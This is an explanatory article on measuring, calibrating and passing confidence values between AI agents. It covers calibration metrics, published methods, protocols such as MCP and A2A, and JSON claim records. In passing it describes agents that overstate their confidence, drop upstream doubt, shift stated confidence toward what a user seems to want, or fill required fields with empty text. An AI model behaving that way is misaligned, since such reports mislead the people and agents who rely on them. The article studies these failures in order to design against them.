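### What the methods need

| Method | What it needs | Where it does not fit |
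|---|---|---|
| SAUP | An uncertainty score for every step, usually from token probabilities, and hand-labelled examples for the learned weights | Models that hide token probabilities, unless another score is available; pipelines where several agents feed into one |
| UProp | Token probabilities and many repeated samples | Steps that nobody can safely repeat, such as payments; urgent tasks; pipelines where several agents feed into one |
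| PropUQ-MAS | A record of which outputs each agent used, and an uncertainty score for each output | Pipelines that do not log what agents read; outside services that report only an answer |

In a pipeline that mixes models, raw entropy can also differ greatly in scale from one model to another. Qwen3 models can have several times the entropy of LLaMA models and still be more accurate, so a developer would have to put the scores on a common scale before combining them.

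The tests of all three methods mainly measured how well each method ranks answers from most to least doubtful. That ranking is enough to decide which requests a person should check first. The tests do not show that answers with a score of 0.469 are wrong 47% of the time, so a developer should test that separately before presenting the score as a probability in an approval request.

Token probabilities and repeated samples also miss the doubt about the certificate, which comes from a registry that didn't respond. Lin and colleagues point out that examining a model's internals can't provide an estimate of uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings. PropUQ-MAS can use a stated chance of error instead of token probabilities, so a developer could enter the certificate's 40% directly, provided the research agent had good grounds for the number.

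## Where does a confidence value come from, and can it be trusted?

A confidence value is worth preserving only if it had some basis. If the research agent made up its 60%, a pipeline that preserves the number gives the manager false precision, and the manager might have been more careful without it. This is probably the most serious objection to preserving confidence. Whether it holds depends on where agents get their numbers and how well those numbers match actual outcomes.

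### Measuring calibration

Suppose an agent makes 20 claims about certificates, states 80% confidence in each, and somebody later finds out which were true.

| What the agent had | Claims stated at 80% | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry reply from that day | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| An old copy only | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All claims | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The agent is perfectly calibrated over all 20 claims. But if a manager sees only the claims from old copies, just 60% of them are correct, even though they are labelled 80%.

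Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true − average stated confidence|

All 20 claims fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.80| = 0 and doesn't reveal the problem with old copies. The ECE can also change with the number and width of the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this can change which method looks best. Small bins can also look miscalibrated by chance. If an agent's 80% claims are true 80% of the time, a bin of ten will contain exactly eight true claims only about 30% of the time.

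The Brier score avoids bins. It averages the squared difference between each stated confidence c and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − Y)²

Each true claim stated at 80% adds 0.04 to the total and each false one adds 0.64, so the agent's Brier score is (16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/20 = 0.16. If it had stated 100% for claims based on a registry reply and 60% for claims based on an old copy, its score would have been 0.12. The ECE is zero in both cases, but the Brier score is lower, and therefore better, when the agent distinguishes the two kinds of claim.

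A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it mixes calibration with how predictable the claims were. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is poor for certificates but the best anyone can do for fair coin tosses. AUROC doesn't detect miscalibration of this kind: it would stay the same if every confidence value were 20 points too high. All of these measures also require someone to check whether the claims were true, which often never happens for claims in the middle of a pipeline.

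### Sources of a number

A developer can get a confidence value in five main ways. In the table, a closed model is one that developers can use only through the provider's online service.

| Source | Extra cost | Works with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | Almost none | Only if the provider reveals them |
| A number the model states | About one line of text | Yes |
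| Agreement among repeated samples | One full answer per sample | Yes |
| A probe of the model's internal state | Almost none per step, after training | No |
| Past success rate on similar tasks | A short prompt, plus a store of past cases with known outcomes | Yes |

Models compute token probabilities as they generate an answer, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most providers of frontier models don't offer them. Token probabilities also reflect an answer's wording more than its truth. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a model that is sure of the answer can still spread its probability across several phrasings.

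The easiest way to get a confidence value is to ask the model for one, and this works for a long report or a program as well as for a one-word answer. But models tend to give high, round numbers, and the number can shift with what the user seems to want.

A developer can estimate confidence by running the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. If ten replies about the certificate are all worded differently, but six mean "valid", three mean "expired" and one means "can't tell", counting each wording as a separate answer gives the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, while counting meanings gives 1.30. Actions are harder to group than sentences, because two different database queries may return the same rows and the same query may return different rows an hour later. Sampling ten times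 at every step of a 50-step task would also take 500 generations.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict whether the model's answer is right. It takes little enough compute to run at every step, but the developer needs access to the model's internals. In their literature survey, Lin and colleagues found no test of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for an agent's actions over a long task.

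Past success rates bring in information from outside the current run. Zhang and colleagues built a method called XConf on this idea:

1. The model does the task, writes a short reflection and states a confidence.
2. XConf looks up the 50 most similar past cases, counting a case as similar if both the task and the stated confidence were close.
3. It takes the share of those cases that the model got right.
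4. It shows the model these cases, with the lesson the model wrote after each outcome, and asks for a revised confidence.
5. It averages the share from step 3 and the revised confidence.

Averaged over four models, XConf had the lowest calibration error and ranked answers best on all nine sets of tasks, three of which were agent tasks. In 23 of 24 comparisons, it ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten samples did. Those comparisons appear to leave out the agent tasks, which were impractical to run ten times. Holding back the 10% of agent runs with the lowest XConf confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

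The method needs a record of graded cases, and a record from another model fails where the two models make different mistakes. But the method could base the research agent's number on past results. If 30 of the agent's last 50 certificates with an old copy and no registry reply had turned out valid, "60%" would be an observed rate.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also learns from past outcomes. It trains a separate calibrator on whole agent runs, because the final output alone may not show what went wrong earlier.

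### UA-ChatDev: deciding when to check more

A confidence value can trigger a check even if no person sees it. *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) adds such a trigger to ChatDev, a team of AI agents that designs, writes and tests software. After each subtask, the system computes an uncertainty score from the token probabilities of the agent's response. If the score is above a threshold, the system searches the web and adds the results to the agent's context before work continues.

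Each subtask has its own threshold, because a code review is much longer than a one-line acknowledgement. The system sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for past responses that led to code passing the next subtask, so about one good response in ten will trigger an unnecessary search. The threshold doesn't determine how many bad responses the system catches.

Ogunsusi and colleagues scored the resulting programs for completeness, whether they ran, and how well they matched the request, then multiplied the three scores to get an overall quality score. Adding the uncertainty mechanism raised that score from 0.578 to 0.649 with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and from 0.557 to 0.596 with Gemma 2 9B. With Qwen, the share of programs that ran rose from 78% to 86%. The Qwen version took about 306 seconds and 40,500 tokens per program, compared with 148 seconds and 22,900 tokens for the original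 ChatDev, though the two may have used different models.

It is not clear that uncertainty caused the improvement. The published formula turns the log-probabilities p of a response's tokens into shares z, and then takes the negative log of their average:

z(k) = exp(p(k)) / Σ exp(p(j)), u = −log(average of z)

The paper doesn't define what j runs over. If it runs over the n tokens of the response, the shares add up to 1, their average is always 1/n, and the score u is log n, which measures only length. With the fallback threshold of 0.5, which applies when a subtask has fewer than 50 good past responses, every response of two or more tokens would then trigger a search, since log 2 is 0.69. The code may do something more sensible than the formula. But the experiment had no version that searched at random or after long responses, so the gain may have come from searching the web more often.

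### Agents forecasting their own success

Lin and colleagues asked agents after every step how likely they were to succeed at the whole task, then compared these forecasts with the results. They tested the agents on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do chores. A gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

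| Model and task | Success rate | ECE, all steps together | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 but had about twice the calibration error. The gap between Gemini's confidence and its accuracy late in the run is based on only 13 forecasts, but all four runs became more overconfident towards the end.

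Part of the reason may be that runs going badly last longer. Qwen2.5 got 77% of the questions right when it finished in three steps and 13% when it used all six. An agent should therefore lower its forecast substantially by its sixth step, but these agents didn't lower theirs enough. In the household task, a simple formula using only the step number ranked runs better than either model's own forecast. The step number was much less useful on the questions, where most runs were short.

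Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance (AUROC 0.293), so runs with higher forecasts were more likely to fail. Lin and colleagues then adjusted the forecasts to match past results. The calibration error fell below 0.001 because every adjusted forecast was nearly the same, about 11%. A developer who looked only at calibration error would have picked this as the best of the methods tested, although its forecasts no longer distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

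The agents also stated their confidence in each action. In the household task, these numbers were too low on average, while the late forecasts for the whole task were far too high. A field called "confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what the confidence is about. The agents' average underconfidence in their actions didn't help them notice their mistakes either. At the step where a run first went wrong, both models in the household task gave that action about 85% confidence on average.

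Correcting the confidence values takes little data. On HotpotQA, 25 runs with known outcomes were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were almost always enough. More data did not improve the ranking.

### Current frontier models

The household results come from small open models, so they could be out of date for a company that uses the best models available. More recent tests still find overconfidence, but less of it in stronger models.

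In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points on two benchmarks. The other two, with about 9 billion parameters each, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. An agent that passes a confidence value to another agent should therefore also identify the model that produced it.

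GPT-5.6 Sol has a different problem, which is that its confidence values hardly vary. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models as agents answering questions. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence in them was 98.5, but only 83% were right. A rule that sent only answers below 90 to a human reviewer would have let through all 21 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence values varied more.

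When and how an agent is asked for its confidence also matters. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to separate successes from failures better before starting a task than when reviewing their finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that calibration varied with the type of tool an agent used and improved with training that rewarded both accuracy and calibration.

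Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence value would therefore not solve the problem. But in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer can't choose a model on accuracy alone.

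### Turning numbers into words

An agent can distort even a good confidence value when it puts the number into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, presented as if from another prediction system. Each model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

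The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger terms went with higher values, with a penalty for terms the model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. Most models chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data. Giving them the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

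The certainty test was arguably unfair because a model lost marks for never using "completely uncertain", which would have been a strange description of any of the sets. Even in the least certain sets, the estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

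For the certificate, this suggests that a good model could turn 60% into a suitable word but might not find a word for how thin the evidence is. The sentence "My copy is from March" shows how thin it is without using a scale.

### Is a weak number better than none?

Whether a poorly calibrated confidence value is worth passing on depends on what would replace it. An agent that says 77% for every task but succeeds at only 22%, like some of those tested by Kaddour and colleagues, would have a Brier score of 0.47 (lower is better). Stripping the number would leave a plain claim of success, and a reader who took that as 100% would score 0.78. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Passing on the bad number is therefore better than passing on false certainty, but much worse than admitting with a 50% that nobody knows.

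An agent can also report its evidence and assumptions, not just a number. The research agent could write: "My confidence is low. I have one copy, from March, and the registry did not answer. I am assuming that nobody has revoked the certificate since. I don't know whether the supplier has a newer one." If the true chance of validity were 30% instead of 60%, the whole message would still be true, and the manager would know to phone the registry. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, words also conveyed doubt better than a numerical score.

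The coarse level needs a rule, or "low" is just another made-up value. The company might define "high" as a registry reply from the past week and "low" as a document that nobody has checked against the registry. Software could then set the level from the log of registry queries, without asking the model to rate its confidence in the certificate. This loses detail, because a 60% claim and a 20% claim may both come out as "low". Lin and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off, in which a coarse but reliable level may limit the worst harm when finer estimates are inaccurate.

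A developer should leave a confidence value out of the approval request if nobody has compared such values with outcomes on similar tasks, or if a comparison showed that they don't separate true claims from false ones. Llama's household forecasts would fail that test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's near-constant 98.5 would be little help in choosing which answers to check. The developer should also leave the value out if it measures something else, such as how predictable the wording was.

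By this standard, the research agent's 60% belongs in the request if it came from 50 earlier certificates, but not if the model just produced it when asked. In the second case the field should read "no reliable estimate", because a later agent could take a blank to mean there was no doubt. The developer should still log the 60%, since comparing it with the registry's eventual report is the only way to find out whether such numbers are reliable enough to include in future requests.

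## What should a message between agents contain?

For each claim, a message between agents should state how likely the claim is to be true, the evidence for it, the sender's assumptions, any open questions and whether anyone has checked the claim. A claim record is a message that holds this information for one claim in named fields that software can read. If the research agent had sent a record about the supplier's certificate, the analysis agent could still have written "is compliant", but a program could have compared the two messages and rejected the second.

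Developers usually write such records in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. The table defines eleven fields. In it, "software" means ordinary code that copies values from logs or applies a fixed rule, without calling a language model.

| Field | Meaning | Who may write it | Allowed values | If missing or vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that stays with the claim | Software | A unique code | Later agents can't tell a copy from a new claim |
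| Claim and scope | One statement, and what and when it covers | The agent making the claim | A sentence that could be true or false, plus its limits | A claim about a document becomes a claim about the supplier |
| Likelihood | The chance that the claim is true | A separate estimator or a formula; the agent itself only if the basis shows it | 0 to 1, or "no_reliable_estimate" | Readers treat the claim as certain |
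| Basis | Where the likelihood came from | Software | "past_cases", "calculated", "model_stated" or "human_judgement", with details | An invented 60% looks like a measured one |
| Evidence | Sources, their dates, how they bear on the claim, and their overall strength | Software adds sources, dates and strength; the agent marks how each item bears on the claim | Saved documents or logged tool calls; strength "high", "medium" or "low" | Nobody sees that the copy dates from March |
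| Assumptions | What the claim or its likelihood takes as true without a check | The agent or a person | A list, "none_found" or "not_assessed" | Nobody knows what could make the number wrong |
| Unknowns | Open questions that could change the claim or the decision | The agent or a person | A list of questions, "none_found" or "not_assessed" | An uneasy manager doesn't know what to check |
| Verification status | Whether anyone has checked the claim, and the result | Software, or the person who checked | "not_attempted", "no_result", "confirmed" or "refuted" | A failed check looks like a pass |
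| Alternatives | Other possibilities the agent considered | The agent | A list, "none_found" or "not_assessed" | A near-tie looks like a clear winner |
| Parent claims | Earlier claims on which this one depends | Software, from its log of what the agent read | Identifiers, or an empty list | Three copies of an estimate count as three sources |
| Expiry | The date by which somebody must check again | Software, under a company rule | A date | October's estimate supports a contract in spring |

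An agent should not set the confidence or verification fields for its own work. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a system with a similar separation. A model breaks a goal into small claims and links each one to evidence from an agent's run, and a separate estimator then assigns the confidence values. The verification status needs a stricter separation, because a second model's approval cannot substitute for a reply from a registry.

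### The research agent's record

This record assumes that the 60% is the observed rate from 50 similar past cases.

```json
{
  "id": "cert-1",
  "claim": "The supplier's safety certificate is valid",
  "scope": "Certificate 4471 only, on 2026-10-05",
  "likelihood": 0.60,
  "basis": {"method": "past_cases", "valid": 30, "total": 50},
  "evidence": {
    "strength": "low",
    "items": [
      {"id": "doc-12", "source": "copy of certificate",
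       "date": "2026-03-12", "relation": "supports"},
      {"id": "call-17", "source": "registry query",
       "date": "2026-10-05", "relation": "unverified",
       "result": "no_reply"}
    ]
  },
  "assumptions": ["This supplier is typical of the 50 earlier cases"],
  "unknowns": ["What status does the registry show?"],
  "verification": "no_result",
  "alternatives": ["expired", "revoked"],
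  "parents": [],
  "recheck_by": "2026-10-12"
}
```

The labels "doc-12" and "call-17" refer to a saved document and a logged tool call, so anyone with access to the log can look at the evidence itself. The value "unverified" comes from *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, where a piece of evidence can support a claim, undermine it or mark a missing check. In that scheme, missing evidence makes a claim uncertain but doesn't count against it. For example, the registry's failure to respond doesn't count against the certificate, since a server can be down whether or not a certificate is valid.

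The counts in the basis field show how rough the 60% is: with 30 valid certificates out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 46% to 73%. The basis also helps a developer decide how to use the number. Xia and colleagues note that ranking cases for inspection needs only a useful order, while automatic control needs a reliable threshold. A developer could reasonably use an estimate from 50 cases to put this certificate near the top of a list of things to check, but not to have software sign the contract at 0.60 and refuse at 0.55.

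The expiry field is called "recheck_by" because the certificate has its own expiry date. After the recheck date, the claim may still be true, but no agent should rely on it until somebody has checked it again.

### Fields that are easy to merge

A message should state likelihood and strength of evidence separately. Suppose a factory has tested 10,000 parts and 60% passed. The claim that the next part will pass has a likelihood of 0.60 and strong evidence, and another hundred tests would hardly change the number. The claim about the certificate has the same likelihood, but one phone call to the registry could move it close to 0 or 1. A manager who sees only "0.60" can't tell which claim is worth a phone call. US intelligence analysts keep the two separate under Directive 203 for a similar reason.

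The message still needs the strength field alongside the basis. The research agent's number is based on 50 cases, but its only evidence about this particular certificate is one old copy.

An empty list of unknowns is also ambiguous. The agent may have looked for open questions and found none, or it may never have looked. The values "none_found" and "not_assessed" distinguish these cases, and software should treat a missing field as an error instead of assuming either value. An empty list of parent claims is not ambiguous, because the log shows whether the agent read any earlier claims.

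An assumption is something the agent has taken as true and built on, while an unknown is a question it has left open. Somebody should test an assumption before relying on the resulting number, and should answer an unknown if the answer could change the decision.

An agent could easily put the risk that somebody revoked the certificate after March in the wrong field. If some of the 50 earlier certificates turned out to be revoked, the 60% already includes that risk, and "revoked" belongs among the alternatives. If the record listed "nobody has revoked the certificate" as an assumption instead, a careful manager might lower the 60% for a risk it already covers. An agent that had no past cases and looked only at the expiry date printed on the copy would have to list that assumption.

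Each claim in a message should also have its own confidence score. Suppose the drafting agent's message contains four claims, with a likelihood of 0.99 each for the price, the delivery date and the supplier's address, and 0.60 for the certificate. The average is 0.89, which looks safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.58, which is low enough to signal a problem but doesn't identify the doubtful claim. Shi and colleagues make a related complaint that single scores often can't show why an output is risky or what to do about it. The record's open question about the registry shows both why the certificate claim is uncertain and what to check.

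For the same reason, one record should hold one claim. The analysis agent's original sentence, "The supplier holds a safety certificate and is compliant", would need two records.

### The analysis agent's record

The analysis agent's job was to get from the certificate to the company's safety rules. If it followed the calculation from earlier, its record would look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "comply-1",
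  "claim": "The supplier meets our safety rules",
  "scope": "Parts in this contract, on 2026-10-05",
  "likelihood": 0.61,
  "basis": {
    "method": "calculated",
    "formula": "0.60 * 0.95 + 0.40 * 0.10",
    "inputs": [
      {"value": 0.60, "meaning": "certificate valid",
       "from": "cert-1"},
      {"value": 0.95, "meaning": "meets rules if valid",
       "from": "model_stated"},
      {"value": 0.10, "meaning": "meets rules if not valid",
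       "from": "model_stated"}
    ]
  },
  "evidence": {
    "strength": "low",
    "items": [
      {"id": "doc-12", "source": "copy of certificate",
       "date": "2026-03-12", "relation": "supports"},
      {"id": "call-17", "source": "registry query",
       "date": "2026-10-05", "relation": "unverified",
       "result": "no_reply"}
    ]
  },
  "assumptions": ["This supplier is typical of the 50 earlier cases"],
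  "unknowns": [
    "What status does the registry show?",
    "Does the certificate cover these parts?",
    "Does the supplier hold a newer certificate?"
  ],
  "verification": "not_attempted",
  "alternatives": "not_assessed",
  "parents": [
    {"id": "cert-1",
     "claim": "The supplier's safety certificate is valid"}
  ],
  "recheck_by": "2026-10-12"
}
```

The new record repeats the premise in words and includes the failed registry query. An identifier alone would be shorter, but a later agent that never opened "cert-1" would not know that the premise was in doubt.

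The agent adds two questions of its own, which are the reasons for the 0.95 and the 0.10.

Only the 0.60 is based on past cases. The model supplied the other two inputs, 0.95 and 0.10. Changing the 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the likelihood from 0.61 to 0.55, and changing the 0.10 to 0.30 raises it to 0.69. The label "model_stated" lets later software withhold the 0.61 from an approval request until somebody has compared such numbers with outcomes.

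Verification status does not pass from parent to child. Even if the registry had confirmed the certificate, "comply-1" would remain "not_attempted", because nobody had checked the supplier against the safety rules. The recheck date does carry over, because a conclusion shouldn't be relied on for longer than its premise.

### Empty answers and how to reject them

A required field guarantees that an agent will write something in it. Language models are good at producing text that fits a form, so an agent can fill in every field without giving the reader any useful information.

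| Empty answer | Validation rule |
|---|---|
| Claim: "Supplier status is acceptable" | The scope must identify an object and a date |
| Likelihood: 0.80; basis: "expert judgement" | The basis must name a method from the fixed list and give its details, such as the number of past cases |
| Evidence: "Internal and external sources" | Each item must match a saved document or a logged tool call |
| Assumptions: "Standard assumptions apply" | Each entry must state something that could turn out false |
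| Unknowns: "Some uncertainty remains" | Each entry must be a question that a specific check could answer |
| Verification: "Reviewed" | Only the program or person that made the check may set the status |
| Recheck by: 2099-12-31 | The date may not be later than the company's limit or any parent's date |

Ordinary code can enforce most of these rules. A person or a second model has to judge whether an assumption could turn out false, although code can help by flagging a sentence that appears in many unrelated records.

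Some gaps show up only when software compares a record with the log or with earlier records:

1. Every failed tool call must appear in the evidence of at least one record.
2. A question that a parent leaves open must stay in the child's unknowns until new evidence answers it.
3. A record may copy its parent's likelihood only if the claim and scope are identical.
4. Software must recalculate every likelihood marked "calculated" and reject the record if the result differs.
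5. An evidence item counts once, however many records cite it.

Together, the first two rules would have stopped the analysis agent's original message, which dropped the registry query. The third would have stopped "the supplier is 60% likely to be compliant".

The field for unknowns should allow "none_found", because an agent that must list at least one unknown will invent one when it has nothing to report, and people will learn to skip the field. Too many records marked "not_assessed" would also be a problem, but a developer could at least count them.

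Some fields are likely to get uninformative answers. tianpan.co's *Epistemic Trust in Agent Chains*, a practitioner's article, proposes that subagents return a coarse confidence level, a flag for incomplete context, a recommendation on whether to check the answer and a signal that the question matched the agent's training. The incomplete-context flag is useful when software can set it, for example when a document was too long to load. But an agent can't reliably know what its training covered, and the article warns that agents outside their area of competence tend to give confident, plausible answers instead of admitting doubt.

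A record that passes validation follows the rules, but its claim may still be false, and a careless label can obscure this difference. In an example from *message format*, the documentation for one agent framework's messages, the data for a customer's order is labeled "validated": true beside the name of a schema. The label probably means that the order has the right fields, but a later agent could take it to mean that somebody had confirmed the order with the customer. A name such as "format_valid" would be safer.

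### Toulmin's layout of arguments

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a similar set of parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, left out much of what people do when they defend a claim. In his best-known example, someone argues that a man called Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda, then a British colony.

| Toulmin's part | Harry | The certificate | Field in the claim record |
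|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The certificate is valid | Claim |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | The copy from March | Evidence |
| Warrant, the rule that links data to claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Certificates with an old copy are often still valid | Basis |
| Backing, the support for the rule | The nationality laws | The 50 earlier cases | Basis |
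| Qualifier | "Presumably" | "About 60% likely" | Likelihood |
| Rebuttal, the conditions that would defeat the claim | Unless both his parents were foreigners, or he has become an American | Unless it has expired or somebody has revoked it | Alternatives |

In Toulmin's layout, the qualifier expresses how strongly the data and the warrant support the claim. An agent that strengthens "presumably" to "certainly" should therefore be able to point to better data or a better warrant. The rebuttal is just as useful in a pipeline because it gives the next agent specific exceptions to check for.

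Toulmin was analysing a single argument, so his layout has no place for an identifier, a verification status or a date for the next check. A message between agents needs those fields when one agent's claim becomes another agent's data.

### An agent language with an uncertainty operator

Software engineers had their own answer more than twenty years ago. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, founded in 1996, developed a standard language for messages between programs. Each message had a declared purpose, such as "inform", "request" or "confirm", and a logical definition of when an agent could send it. FIPA (2002) wrote these definitions with three operators for an agent i and a statement p:

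- Bᵢp means that i believes p.
- Uᵢp means that i is uncertain about p but thinks it more likely true than false.
- Cᵢp means that i wants p to be true.

The definition of "inform", where agent i tells agent j that p is true, was

precondition: Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)

intended effect: Bⱼp

The first part of the precondition requires the sender to believe p. Under the second part, the sender must not think that the receiver, j, already believes p or its opposite (Bifⱼp) or leans toward one of them (Uifⱼp).

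In this logic, an agent couldn't both believe something and be uncertain about it. At 60%, the research agent would be uncertain about the certificate, so it couldn't use "inform" to say that the certificate was valid. It could still use "inform" to report its own uncertainty, because the logic assumed that agents always know their own attitudes. The analysis agent would then have broken the standard if it stripped out that uncertainty and stated that the certificate was valid, unless it had come to believe so itself.

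The word "confirm" also had a more precise meaning than it usually does today. An agent could confirm a claim only if it believed the claim and believed that the receiver was uncertain about it. A registry agent, for example, could confirm that the certificate was valid only after learning that the receiver was unsure.

But the operator did not express degrees of confidence, so 51% and 95% counted as the same attitude. An agent could get around this by stating a probability in the content of the message, because it could fully believe that "the chance of validity is 60%". The standard also left the receiver to decide how far to trust a sender. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent obeyed the definitions.

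That weakness was hard to repair because, as *Coral Protocol* (2025) notes, a developer can't directly inspect what another agent "believes". According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), the language's complexity and wordy encoding confined it to academic and defence projects. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that even agents that followed the standard needed extra agreements before they could work together. The Swiss organisation behind the standard dissolved in 2005.

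These explanations concern the language as a whole, so its failure doesn't show that recording uncertainty is a bad idea. It does suggest basing the rules on things software can inspect. A program can test whether "call-17" exists and whether the registry replied, but not whether the research agent believes its claim.

### Current protocols and frameworks

Current protocols let developers add a claim record but don't define one. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols for communication between agents or between agents and tools. Most had good support for delivering messages and defining their format, but little for clarifying an ambiguous request or verifying that an action matched its intended meaning. Developers have to handle those tasks in prompts and custom code, which makes it harder to connect systems from different teams.

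The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of MCP's July 2026 specification, allows a tool to return any JSON value and lets the developer publish a schema for it. The server must then follow the schema, and the program that receives the result should check the result against it. A developer could therefore require a registry tool to return a status, a date and a source.

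MCP's standard labels for content cover only its intended audience, its priority and the date of its last change. The March date can go in the last of these. Priority is a number, such as 0.9 in the specification's example, and can look like a confidence value, but it describes importance. An image of an expired certificate could correctly have a high priority.

MCP also marks a failed tool call with the field "isError". If the registry tool reports its timeout as an error, software could use this field to enforce the rule that every failed call must appear in a record. But MCP does not require an agent to mention the error when it passes its conclusion to the next agent.

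The specification recommends that programs show users a tool's inputs before sensitive operations. If the company's contract-signing tool required a claim record as an input, a program that followed this advice would show the manager the unanswered registry query. Raw JSON would be a bad way to present the query, but the manager could still see it.

In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gave 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next Model Context Protocol specification. Developers can also write optional extensions to the current specification, but a program could ignore an uncertainty label added this way. For example, a program that doesn't support the project's draft extension for transferring files ignores its special label and treats the file argument as ordinary data.

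Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents that Google introduced in 2025, has no separate object for a claim or its confidence. Its data model covers tasks, messages, agent descriptions, content parts, finished outputs and extensions. A claim record could travel as structured data, which a guide to version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation lists as one of four types of content part, along with text, raw content and URLs. It could also be an extension. A2UI, an existing extension for user interfaces, is identified by a URL and carries some of its data in a message's metadata. A program can request extensions through a parameter that pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation for A2A's Go library, calls "A2A-Extensions".

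A2A lets agents work together without revealing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. They can still send a claim record, since sources, dates and open questions describe the claim, not the agent's private reasoning. But a supplier's agent could reasonably refuse to share documents. The buyer's software should then enter "no_reliable_estimate" and "not_assessed" instead of supplying its own values.

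Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build pipelines, are similarly open. LangGraph lets developers define the data that agents share, and OpenAI's Agents SDK lets them define the format of an agent's output, so either can hold a claim record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample message format with a sender, a receiver, a time, a text and one of eight purposes. The format has no confidence field, but its free-form metadata could hold a confidence level, and the sample code adds any metadata to the next agent's prompt. One of the eight purposes, "inform", now means only sharing information, without FIPA's requirement that the sender believe it.

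The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard for provenance (2013) describes which activity produced a piece of data and which earlier data that activity used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that language model agents also need records of the claims they generate and the evidence for or against each one. In a message between agents, PROV could supply the links to documents and parent claims, and a developer would add the likelihood, assumptions and unknowns.

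If several companies adopt such fields, they will also have to agree on what the fields mean. One company's "likelihood" might be the chance that a claim is true, and another's might be the model's confidence in its wording. Both would be numbers between 0 and 1, so a format check would not catch the difference.

### Cost and a shorter record

Without line breaks and indentation, the research agent's record is about 640 characters long (probably around 200 tokens), roughly five times the length of its original two sentences. Twenty such records would take about 4,000 tokens, so two later agents reading all of them would process about 8,000 extra tokens. That overhead is small for a supplier contract but wasteful for a pipeline that sorts thousands of routine emails.

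The model has to write only the claim, scope, assumptions, unknowns and alternatives, which make up about 40% of the record. Software can fill in the rest from logs and rules. The larger burden probably falls on the developer, who has to connect the logs, collect past outcomes and decide what counts as strong evidence.

A low-stakes step can use four fields:

```json
{"id": "cert-1",
 "claim": "The supplier's safety certificate is valid",
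 "verification": "no_result",
 "caveat": "About 60% likely; copy from March; registry did not answer"}
```

This takes about a quarter of the space, and the next agent can still see how far to trust the claim. It rules out most automatic checks, because a program can't reliably separate the likelihood, evidence and open question in the caveat.

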